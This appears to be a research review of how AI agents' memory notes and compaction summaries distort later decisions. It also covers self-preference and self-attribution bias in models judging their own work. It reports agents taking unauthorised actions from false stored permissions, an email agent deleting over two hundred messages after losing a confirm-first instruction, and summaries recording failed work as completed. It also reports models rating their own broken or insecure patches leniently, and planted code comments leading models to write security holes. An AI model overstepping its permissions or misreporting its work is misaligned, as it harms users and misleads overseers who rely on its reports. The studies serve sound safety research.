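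### Why a warning alone makes the agent refuse

The easiest remedy is to label the stored clearance as unverified. When Kwon did this in the access task, unauthorised grants fell from 77% to 18% for Sonnet and to 33% for Haiku. The label had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. When the stored clearance was correct, the label also made Haiku escalate 74% of requests that it should have decided itself.

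A firmer instruction described the stored value as unreliable and required the agent to escalate any decision that depended on it. Unauthorised grants fell to zero on all five models. Kwon then ran the same instruction with a correct clearance in memory, and every model escalated every request, because the clearance was the only information the agent had about Alice and every decision depended on it. The instruction stopped the agent from using any of the entries without helping it identify which were wrong.

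Zhan and colleagues found the same thing with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their action test uses the paired conversations, so the same action is right for one conversation in each pair and wrong for the other.

| What the acting model received | Acted when it shouldn't | Acted when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Flat claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
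| Flat claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Flat claim with a label for its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |

With a flat claim, the two rates are almost equal because both histories produced the same text. The general warning halves both rates. Only the label separates them, because whoever attached it knew the source. In a further test, a model assigned the labels at the writing step, while the original conversation was still available. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and successful actions stayed at about 40%.

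Kwon's most effective remedy also adds information. When three models had access to a directory with Alice's real clearance, they made no unauthorised grants, escalated nothing and got all 30 decisions right. The directory was correct by design, and a second source that copied the first one's mistake wouldn't help. In the case of the maintainer note, the agent could similarly read the project's own record of reviews before deciding that nobody reads its patches.

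Changing the writing prompt also helps. When Kwon told the extracting model to keep any hedge or attribution and never turn a tentative claim into a settled fact, wrong grants on hedged remarks fell from 45% to 10%, and confident statements stayed confident. Zhan and colleagues found that models forced to keep weakly sourced claims upgraded 55.8% of them. That fell to 9.9% when the models were also told to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement.

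### Permissions that nobody gave

Both sets of experiments mostly concern a single claim, whereas *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests permissions that change over time. In its benchmark, EAL-Bench, a writer model reads an organisation's history and maintains a memory of who may do what. An executor model then receives a request and the memory, but not the history. A program hidden from both models determines from the history what is actually allowed.

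In one case, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 with a caterer on lunches and coffee, and later limits this to lunches. A purchasing record then lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The record can't change anyone's permission, but the writer adds refreshments to what it has stored, and the executor orders them.

The study tested seven writers in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. When a writer read the whole history at once, executors took unauthorised actions on about 1% of the requests they should have refused. When it updated its earlier memory piece by piece, as a long-running agent would, the average rose to 14.9% for free text and 27.7% for structured records. Writers created false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, and executors acted on them in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers replaced the faulty memory with a correct one,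 executors took the unauthorised action in one of 390 trials.

Two kinds of error caused most of this. In procurement and finance, writers mistook a casual restatement for a change in permission. False permissions appeared for 0.5% of unauthorised requests when nobody restated an outdated permission and for 17.5% when someone restated it twice. In cybersecurity, legitimate changes often failed a format check, so the old memory stayed in force.

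One test added a line from the agent's own log to its history after each request, recording what the agent had decided. Memory writers treated these orders and refusals as evidence of what the agent was allowed to do. They created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with 4 in a control where the added lines had no content. The main effect was that the agent did less legitimate work. After three rounds, the share of legitimate requests it carried out was 14.3 points lower than in the control, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

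The safeguards had drawbacks. One filter kept only permissions whose cited sources all had the authority to grant them. It cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because it deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague without that authority. Having the writer list only changes, which ordinary code then applied, cut unauthorised actions from 23.4% to 9.3% and legitimate ones from 93.0% to 68.6%. An instruction to record only what an authorised person had granted worked well in procurement and finance but nearly doubled unauthorised actions in cybersecurity, where it led to more rejected updates.

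Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three steps avoided this trade-off. It cut unauthorised actions to 4.3% without reducing legitimate ones, but used up to three times as much input. The result depended heavily on when the rebuild happened. In a small procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the last rebuild came after the misleading messages and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the last rebuild. The cases are synthetic, and Claude Opus 4.8 helped draft them, so the rates may not carry over to real offices. The difference between reading everything and updating piece by piece is more likely to carry over, because it depends on how much of the history the memory writer can read.

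### Unfinished work recorded as complete

Compaction summaries can lose an instruction as easily as a hedge. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 San Francisco Standard report about an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction when the software compacted its context, and it deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

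A memory entry can also record unfinished work as finished. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a Claude Code session in July 2026 in which a script sent a series of queries to an outside service. The first two results appeared on the screen, but the system's time limit stopped the script before it saved them. The compaction summary recorded both queries as completed, with results. A new session, running a different version of Claude, accepted the results as confirmed, and so did the paper's author, until a check of the output file found no successful results.

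The summary dropped the exit code, the number a program returns when it stops, which here showed that the script had not ended normally. Exit codes are a kind of hedge that the operating system provides automatically, and a summary could easily include them. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one person's sessions over two days. The account is also slightly odd, since the output file listed 11 failed queries although the script had supposedly stopped before saving anything.

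*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes an agent that had to audit 64 files in 16 phases and, over 138 compactions, lost track of which files belonged to which phase. It skipped two phases, invented a numbering that reached "Phase 52: Files 203–206", and searched for a task specification that had never existed. The numbering was arithmetically consistent, so a later session reading only the summary would have had little reason to doubt it.

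### Notes on the agent's own reasoning

Most of this evidence concerns what users said, what colleagues wrote or what programs returned, but the maintainer note records a conclusion the agent reached itself. Nobody appears to have measured how often hedges disappear when an agent writes down its own reasoning. The agent might drop fewer hedges than a separate consolidation model would, because its doubts are still in its context. But it might drop more if it writes the note after settling on a plan.

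*Remembered as Brief* (2026) is the closest test of a model's notes on a user, and it shows why their effect on later answers needs to be measured separately. When a user made a passing remark in an unrelated chat, the models' notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms in 78% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% without the remark. The researchers then checked whether those notes made later answers leave out important information. Only DeepSeek showed a clear increase in omissions, of 8 percentage points, compared with the same chat without the remark.

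*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) comes closest to studying an agent's notes on its own work. A scripted agent chose the more reliable of two tools, and the tool failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, given the lesson and the full record of both tools. One more failure should barely matter, since it lowers the success rate of a tool with 162 successes in 180 runs from 90% to 89.5%. Yet the new session picked the worse tool in 11.6% of runs when it had the lesson, compared with 0.4% when its memory held an irrelevant fact instead.

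The lesson added no evidence, since the new session already knew about the failure. The effect was about 4 percentage points when the record stated that failures were independent of one another, compared with 18 when it didn't. Without that statement, switching tools after a failure is easier to defend, because the tool might be temporarily broken. Six of the 11 models let the chance failure influence their next choice. The three Claude 5.5 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed little or no effect.

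The instructions for writing lessons were part of the cause. Nakayashiki used the published prompts of ReasoningBank, a system that learns from past runs. Its prompt for failed runs requests recovery procedures, which implies that something needs fixing. The rate of worse choices fell to 3.1% with a single prompt for successes and failures that let the model report that nothing needed to change, and to 7.5% with three sentences asking the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time. Nakayashiki measured the tool choices and not the wording of the lessons, so the results don't show whether the lessons omitted that the tool had failed only once or included it and still influenced the next session.

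## Whether models defend conclusions attributed to their own earlier turns

In Nakayashiki's test, a lesson from one unlucky run changed a fresh session's choice of tool, although it added no evidence. The same model had written the lesson, but one by another author might have had the same effect. Testing whether authorship matters requires keeping the text constant and changing only who seems to have written it. Researchers have done this with quiz answers, code patches and political essays, but only in ordinary conversations, not with memory entries.

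### Keeping an answer because it is visible

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3. A second message then gave Gemma advice from a fictional language model and let it change its answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank, and the message gave the adviser an accuracy between 50% and 100%. In half of the conditions Gemma's first answer was still in the conversation, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

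Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the advice it received disagreed with its first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. It never changed its answer when the first one was visible and the advice didn't disagree. Kumaran and colleagues call this tendency to keep a visible answer choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to favour an option more once they have chosen it.

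Some of this stickiness is harmless. Gemma's answers had a random element, so without its first answer it sometimes picked the other option by chance, and seeing the answer stopped that. The change in confidence is harder to justify. The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities Gemma gave the two options, rescaled to match its actual accuracy. A visible first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21. An answer that started at 75% would rise to 96%, as if Gemma had received evidence eight times as likely to appear if the answer was right as if it was wrong. Gemma had received only its own answer to a question it could still read, so its confidence was amplified within a single conversation without new evidence.

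A model could also keep its answer by copying it without rereading the question. To check this, the researchers asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it did perfectly, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials and its own correct answer, when that was left in place, in 8.8%, so it was reading the question.

Text in the prompt might also outweigh knowledge in the weights. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence and the first answer were both there. Gemma still changed its answer less often when it could see its first answer than when it could not (17.2% against 33.2%). In the main text, Kumaran and colleagues describe this bias as about as large as the original one, but in a figure caption they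 describe it as significantly smaller.

In the last control, the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the bias disappeared.

Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, were also more likely to keep an answer they could see. O1-preview changed its answer in 18.1% of trials when the answer was visible and 42.6% when it wasn't. A small DeepSeek model couldn't follow the advice sensibly, so its results are little evidence either way.

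### Giving way too easily

The same experiment found an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds that the answer is right fall from 4:1 to 12:7, or about 63%, so an ideal observer would lose some confidence but keep the answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, it mostly switched after such advice unless its initial confidence was above about 96%. When an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence was below 77%, although the prompt explained that 50% accuracy was random chance.

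Overall, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it would have moved an ideal observer's, and agreement moved it 1.095 times as far. The ratios for GPT-4o were similar, at 2.44 and 1.08. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that, at least in this setting, the models don't have confirmation bias, the habit of giving extra weight to information that supports what one already thinks.

The table gives the average gap between Gemma's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal observer's.

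| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The bottom right cell looks like fairly good judgement mostly because two errors offset each other. With the boost from the visible answer subtracted, disagreement still moved Gemma's confidence twice as far as it should have. Under criticism, the bias towards its own answer brought Gemma closer to the ideal.

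The errors didn't offset each other in GPT-4o. With no advice, it changed its answer 0.7% of the time when the answer was visible and 35.2% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 83.8% and 87.9%. Seeing its own answer made GPT-4o much less likely to change it when there was no advice, but only slightly less likely when the adviser disagreed. GPT-4o therefore showed amplification with hardly any entrenchment.

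Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human approval makes models too deferential. If an agent treats stored conclusions the same way, it would become surer of a note with each session in which nobody objects, then drop it at the first objection, even a weak one. For example, an agent that has correctly recorded that a maintainer wants small patches could abandon the note after one offhand comment.

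### Rating one's own code

Coding agents often review their own work before a person sees it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, to rate actions for correctness or risk on a ten-point scale. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user message in a new context. In the second format, the same action appeared in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same reply. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action more favourably in the last two formats than in the baseline.

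The code tasks came from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects with tests that show whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one. That chance was 0.99 when the model rated its own patches in a new context, 0.92 when the rating was a follow-up, and 0.89 when it came in the same reply as the patch. Most of the inflation in ratings went to broken patches, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch.

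The researchers also planted comments in code files that led models to write security holes. In one setting, the reviewing model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the prompt format implied that it had written the patch. In a simulated office with email tools, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals from low risk in the baseline to high risk for its own action were five to ten times rarer.

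Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it rated risky code did not consistently reduce the bias. Who wrote the patch mattered much more. The bias was strongest when the model had written the patch itself, and it often disappeared for patches by other models, so a developer who tests a reviewer only on stock examples could miss the problem. On essays the models had not written, seven of the ten models were on average harsher when the prompt presented the essay as their own, and Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.4 points.

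### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also fail to correct an error in its own turn that it would correct elsewhere. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply and let the model continue. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the text already contains "The answer is 3". The model ended its reply there when the mistake was in its own turn, but corrected it when the user had written it. Tsui measures the gap as:

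blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)

After some extra training, Llama 3.1 8B solved 55.6% of maths problems when the error was in the user's message and 36.3% when it was in the model's own reply. This relative drop in accuracy, called the blind spot, was 1 − 36.3/55.6, or about 35%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models answering without a reasoning mode, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

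The errors in these tests were artificial or came from other models, so the 64.5% rate does not measure how often models overlook their own mistakes in use. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them in a user message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on the share they could have corrected, because a model that misses an error both in its own output and in a user message may lack the knowledge to correct it.

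Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several popular collections of example answers, the typical answer contained no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "hold on". The Llama model's blind spot on the same maths problems was 97% before its extra training on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, cut the blind spot by an average of 89.3% across models.

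The effect also appears in the model's activations. In Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion weights, Tsui averaged the difference between the activations for an error in the model's turn and those for the same error in the user's turn. Subtracting that average while the model processed its own error made it correct itself more often, whereas a random change of the same size generally didn't. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it must work differently.

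Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, whereas Khullar found that more reasoning did not help. The difference may be due to the tasks. Tsui's models continued solving a problem and could work out the answer again, much as Sinha's thinking models could add up the numbers from the start. Khullar's models had to grade a finished patch without running it. Reasoning may help a model recover from a bad step more than it helps the model judge its completed work.

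### What the prompt says about the author

The bias in Kumaran's experiment disappeared when the prompt said that another model had given the answer. Khullar and colleagues told models that an insecure patch was their own work or another model's, or did not name an author. The average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. Stated authorship seems to have mattered much more in the first experiment than in the second.

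The two experiments put the text in different places. In Kumaran's published prompts, only the user's second message changes, so the answer apparently stayed in the assistant turn. It looked like the model's own work there, but Kumaran told the model it wasn't. Khullar put the patches in a user message in a new context, where they looked like someone else's work, and told the model it had written them.

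| Where the text stands | The prompt names the model as author | The prompt names no author | The prompt names another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant turn | Bias (Kumaran) | Bias (Khullar) | No bias (Kumaran) |
| User turn | Little or no effect (Khullar) | Baseline (Khullar) | Little or no effect (Khullar) |

The results are consistent if a model favours text in its own turn unless the prompt attributes it to another author. A statement about authorship could then remove the bias but not create it. However, this explanation combines results from different tasks and models, and Kumaran and colleagues report the control only for Gemma 3 12B. Their new wording also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have made Gemma give the answer less weight.

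Khullar's tests with patches by other models could help here, but the descriptions of them conflict. According to the main text, the researchers placed other models' patches in the rater's own turn, while according to the appendix, they told the rater that a different model had written the patch. If the appendix is right, the bias disappeared because the prompt named another author, as it did for Gemma. If the main text is right, the raters must have responded to something in the patch itself, perhaps because they prefer their own style. Recognizing their own writing can't be the whole explanation, since Tsui's models left errors uncorrected in their own turn that they had never made.

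### Essays that persuade their author

A text can influence a model without the model treating it as its own. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him on four questions. They told the model that the rating was an unrelated task and asked it not to base its answers on the essay. Even so, compared with a control group that had written about the normal distribution, ratings averaged about one standard deviation higher after a positive essay and about one lower after a negative essay.

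The essay's tone might simply have carried over into the ratings, so the researchers ran a second study with 900 trials. Half of the prompts told GPT-4o to write either a positive or a negative essay. The other half said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. People change their attitudes more when they think they chose freely, and GPT-4o's ratings also shifted more when it was given a choice. After a positive essay, its average rating was 1.24 standard deviations above the overall mean with a choice and 0.85 above without one. After a negative essay, the difference was smaller, with average ratings 1.08 below the mean with a choice and 0.91 below without one. Differences in essay quality, as scored by another model, did not explain the effect of choice.

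Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study and added a condition in which the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings moved with the essay's slant whether the model or the user had written it. Their data support the idea that an essay's tone carries over into the ratings, but they didn't repeat the study of choice. They argue that its result could be another case of a small change in wording greatly affecting a model's output. This is possible, but they didn't test it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al.*, deny that they attributed human feelings to the model and say that new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

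Text can influence a model's later judgements even when it is attributed to someone else. This part of the dispute is agreed, and it is the part that matters most for an agent's notes. An essay shifted later judgements even when it came in a user message, and models accepted Kwon's false clearance under almost any attribution. Putting a note in a different role might stop a model from defending it as its own work, but it wouldn't stop the note's content from influencing what the model does next.

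None of these studies tests escalation of commitment, people's tendency to put more resources into a failing plan because they started it. Khullar and colleagues cite it as a parallel, but their models only gave ratings and had no resources to invest. An agent that keeps following a failing plan from its notes would be a closer parallel.

### The role of a memory entry

Memory entries usually return as tool results or inside someone else's message, so they resemble Khullar's baseline more than a running conversation. Self-attribution bias is therefore probably weaker for notes than for earlier replies. Khullar and colleagues recommend judging an action in a new context to reduce this bias. Tsui suggests that systems with several agents may partly avoid the blind spot because one agent's output reaches another as outside input. Similarly, a single agent that stores a note and reads it back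 in a new session receives its own output as outside input.

Khullar didn't test tool results, which are different from user messages. When an agent opens its memory directory, its request appears in the assistant turn just before the note, which may be enough to imply that the agent wrote the note. A heading such as "your notes from earlier sessions" is less of a worry, since telling a model that it wrote a text made little difference when the text was outside the assistant turn.

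The bias could also act earlier, when an agent writes the note. When the agent decides at the end of a session whether to keep its line about the maintainer, its own speculation and earlier actions are in the assistant turn. These are the conditions under which Khullar's models were too generous. The agent could therefore keep a weak conclusion, or drop the "may" from it, before the note reaches a new session.

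Some software returns a summary in the assistant role after compaction, or replays an old trajectory as if the model had just produced it. These formats seem the most likely to bring the bias back. Khullar and colleagues say they did not study compaction or conversations with many turns. It remains unknown whether models favour the summary as much as the original replies.

### An experiment on message role

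An experiment based on the maintainer example could settle this. An agent would become suspicious on its own after the two-minute rejection and write the note. New sessions would receive the same note as an assistant message, a tool result, a user message or a system message, and the prompt would attribute it to the agent, to another agent or to nobody. Every session, including a control group without the note, would receive the log of the rejection so that all had the same evidence.

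The model in each session would then read the maintainer's detailed review comments and estimate the chance that the maintainer ignores patches. With the invented numbers used earlier, the estimate should be about 5% in every session. If it stays high only when the note is an assistant message, the role is responsible, and software could avoid the problem by returning notes in another role. If it stays higher when a tool result is labelled as the agent's own than when it is labelled as another agent's, the label matters more than Khullar's results suggest. If it stays high in every session with a note, whatever the note's role or label, the content is responsible and returning the note in another role won't help.

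Two more groups of sessions would cover Kumaran's other findings. The first would get no new evidence, so its estimate should stay near 31%, and a rise would be amplification. The second would get an unsupported objection from a user who knows nothing about the maintainer. A large drop in that group's estimate would show that the agent gives up its notes too easily.

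## Whether models recognise and favour text they wrote themselves

A note that returns to an agent as a tool result looks like outside text, but the model could still recognise its own wording or see a heading that names it as the author. Most research on this concerns models that developers use as judges to grade the answers of other models. If a judge favours its own answers, the grades are misleading.

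Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. Self-preference is its tendency to rate its own text above comparable text by others. A model can have self-preference without self-recognition, for example because it favours the style it writes in. A label effect is a change in a rating when the prompt names an author, and it can occur even when the prompt names the wrong one.

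### The first demonstrations

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then read pairs of summaries of the same article, one it had written and one by another model or a person. In one task it was asked which summary it had written, and in the other which was better. The models' choices often depended on which summary came first, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

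GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the stronger GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models also favoured their own summaries. For each pair of models, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries to the other's added up to more than 100%. If both models were impartial, the rates would add up to exactly 100%, for example 60% for GPT-4 and 40% for GPT-3.5.

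Panickssery and colleagues tested whether recognition causes preference by training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference increased linearly with recognition. Judges didn't prefer the trained models' summaries to the old ones, so better summaries don't explain the increase. Models trained on unrelated properties, such as a text's length or vowel count, showed the same relationship. This suggests that training for recognition didn't create the link artificially, but the same pattern would appear if something else caused both recognition and self-preference. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference.

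In another test, the prompt named the author of each summary, sometimes falsely. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary was labelled as its own. The labels made no clear difference to either model on the other collection, or to Llama 2 on either collection.

### Recognising a single text

Models recognise their own text more easily when they see it beside another text. When Panickssery and colleagues showed one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could distinguish authors to any useful degree, and it rarely identified any summary as its own, even those it had written. An agent reading a note in its memory file also has no other version to compare it with.

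In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could recognise their own writing when shown one text at a time. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then said whether it had written each text in the combined collection. Only one text in ten was its own, so a model that always answered "no" would score 90%. Average accuracy was lower than that for both lengths, at 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, so longer texts didn't help.

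The models did no better at choosing the author from a list of all ten, with an accuracy of 10% to 11%. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often associated good writing with those names. Some of the failures may reflect caution or outdated knowledge. GPT-5 almost never claimed a text, and in one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship unless it was certain. In another, it ruled out GPT-5, assuming that GPT-5 hadn't been released.

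In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson and colleagues had models write security questions meant to reveal which answer was their own. Some models scored over 90% on certain questions, but no more than five models scored above 70% on any one question. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models in that study chose the answer they considered best, regardless of who wrote it. This could explain part of Panickssery's correlation. A model that claims the better of two texts as its own will appear to recognise its work whenever it is the better writer, and its answers about authorship and quality will match because it judges both by quality.

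There is also evidence that models can detect their own output. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text on several tasks, while the base model, which had not been trained to converse, did poorly. They also found a direction in the chat model's activations that they could use to make it claim or deny having written almost any text.

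G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition in the probabilities a model gives to the next token. Entropy, which measures how widely those probabilities are spread, was three to four times lower when trained models continued their own replies than when they continued text someone else had put in their place. Part of the reason is that these models largely settle the topic of an open-ended reply before writing the first word, so an opening on another topic makes the next words harder to predict.

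A new session lacks this signal, since the conversation that led to the note is gone and the model can't compare the note with what it was about to write. The model can judge authorship only from regularities in the text, a task that *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls "amnesic authorship attribution".

### Familiar wording

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered an explanation that doesn't need recognition. They propose that judges favour familiar text, and that a model's own text is usually familiar to it. They measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model finds each token of a text easy to predict. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

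perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the four words of "patches go unread here" probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, counting each word as one token. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely options at each word. A stranger wording of the same claim, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/16, has a perplexity of 16. The model is more likely to write the first version, and Wataoka hypothesises that it will also rate that version higher.

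Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers to the same request. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The researchers then examined perplexity in six open models. Five of the six clearly favoured answers with lower perplexity. Four of them chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers with the same perplexity advantage, so authorship seemed to have no further effect. However, this analysis left out GPT-4, which had shown the strongest self-preference, because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexity values.

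Later results suggest that familiarity only partly explains self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared only the quarter of texts that each judge found most predictable. On a measure where 1 means no self-preference, the judges still scored 1.48 on coding tasks, though only 1.03 on health questions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studied judges comparing answers in different languages, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

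Pombal and colleagues also found stronger self-preference for texts that a judge correctly identified as its own. This supports Panickssery's result but has the same weakness, because a judge that labels any text it rates highly as its own will appear to recognise the texts it prefers.

### Whether the preference is deserved

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths, factual and coding questions whose answers could be checked. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, when the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own answer, it was correct 95% to 97% of the time.

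When the judge's own answer was wrong, however, Qwen2.5-72B chose it over a correct answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but tended to favour their own wrong answers more. Reasoning before giving a verdict reduced this bias.

Even this doesn't show that authorship matters. A misunderstanding that led a model to a wrong answer may also lead it to grade that answer as correct, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If s is the probability that the judge votes for an answer over a fixed rival, the remaining bias is:

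bias = s(own inferior answer) − s(another model's inferior answer)

On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1%, 20 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. This difference comes from only 20 problems, and it disappeared for Llama 3.1 70B. In a repeat of Panickssery's experiment, GPT-4 favoured its own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' weaker summaries.

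Across 37,448 comparisons, how hard the question was to judge accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models. With difficulty controlled for, the benefit of reasoning that Chen and colleagues reported also became inconsistent, and Qwen judges sometimes favoured themselves more when they reasoned first.

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used human ratings of 5,364 answers by nine models to adjust for quality, then estimated how many extra points each judge gave its own answers and those of other models from the same family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models from their own families. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated two earlier Claude models. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias,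 and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The overrating was small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.9 and 1.

### What a label does

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues removed the models' own wording by having them choose from prewritten sentences. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. All ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7. A simple program could identify the model from its choices half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

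Without labels, seven judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Chae and colleagues adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two neighbouring scores. The remaining preference was 0.003 points. They take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But every selection in their design has the same phrasing, so the result provides little evidence about familiar wording.

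In the second experiment, the researchers paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had rated about equally. They then described each selection to the judge as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model".

| Who made the selection | Average score, labelled as the judge's own | Average score, labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
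| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, and the real author made almost no difference. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the rest, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both.

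This seems to contradict Khullar and colleagues, who found that naming the author mattered much less than a text's position in the conversation. But their average ratings could still differ by about half a point out of ten, which is compatible with an effect like Chae's. When Chae's team repeated the test with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by only 0.2 points out of ten. It also lowered the feasibility score, so the label doesn't always raise scores.

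### Familiar notes and shared mistakes

These experiments used summaries, answers and story elements, so applying them to memory entries is partly inference. An agent probably can't recognise one line of its own prose, given that models did so badly with 500 words. It can still infer authorship from a heading such as "your notes from earlier sessions". Chae's results suggest that such a heading would make the agent rate the notes slightly higher. An effect of a few tenths of a point is unlikely to turn a suspicion about a maintainer into a settled belief, though it could change a close decision.

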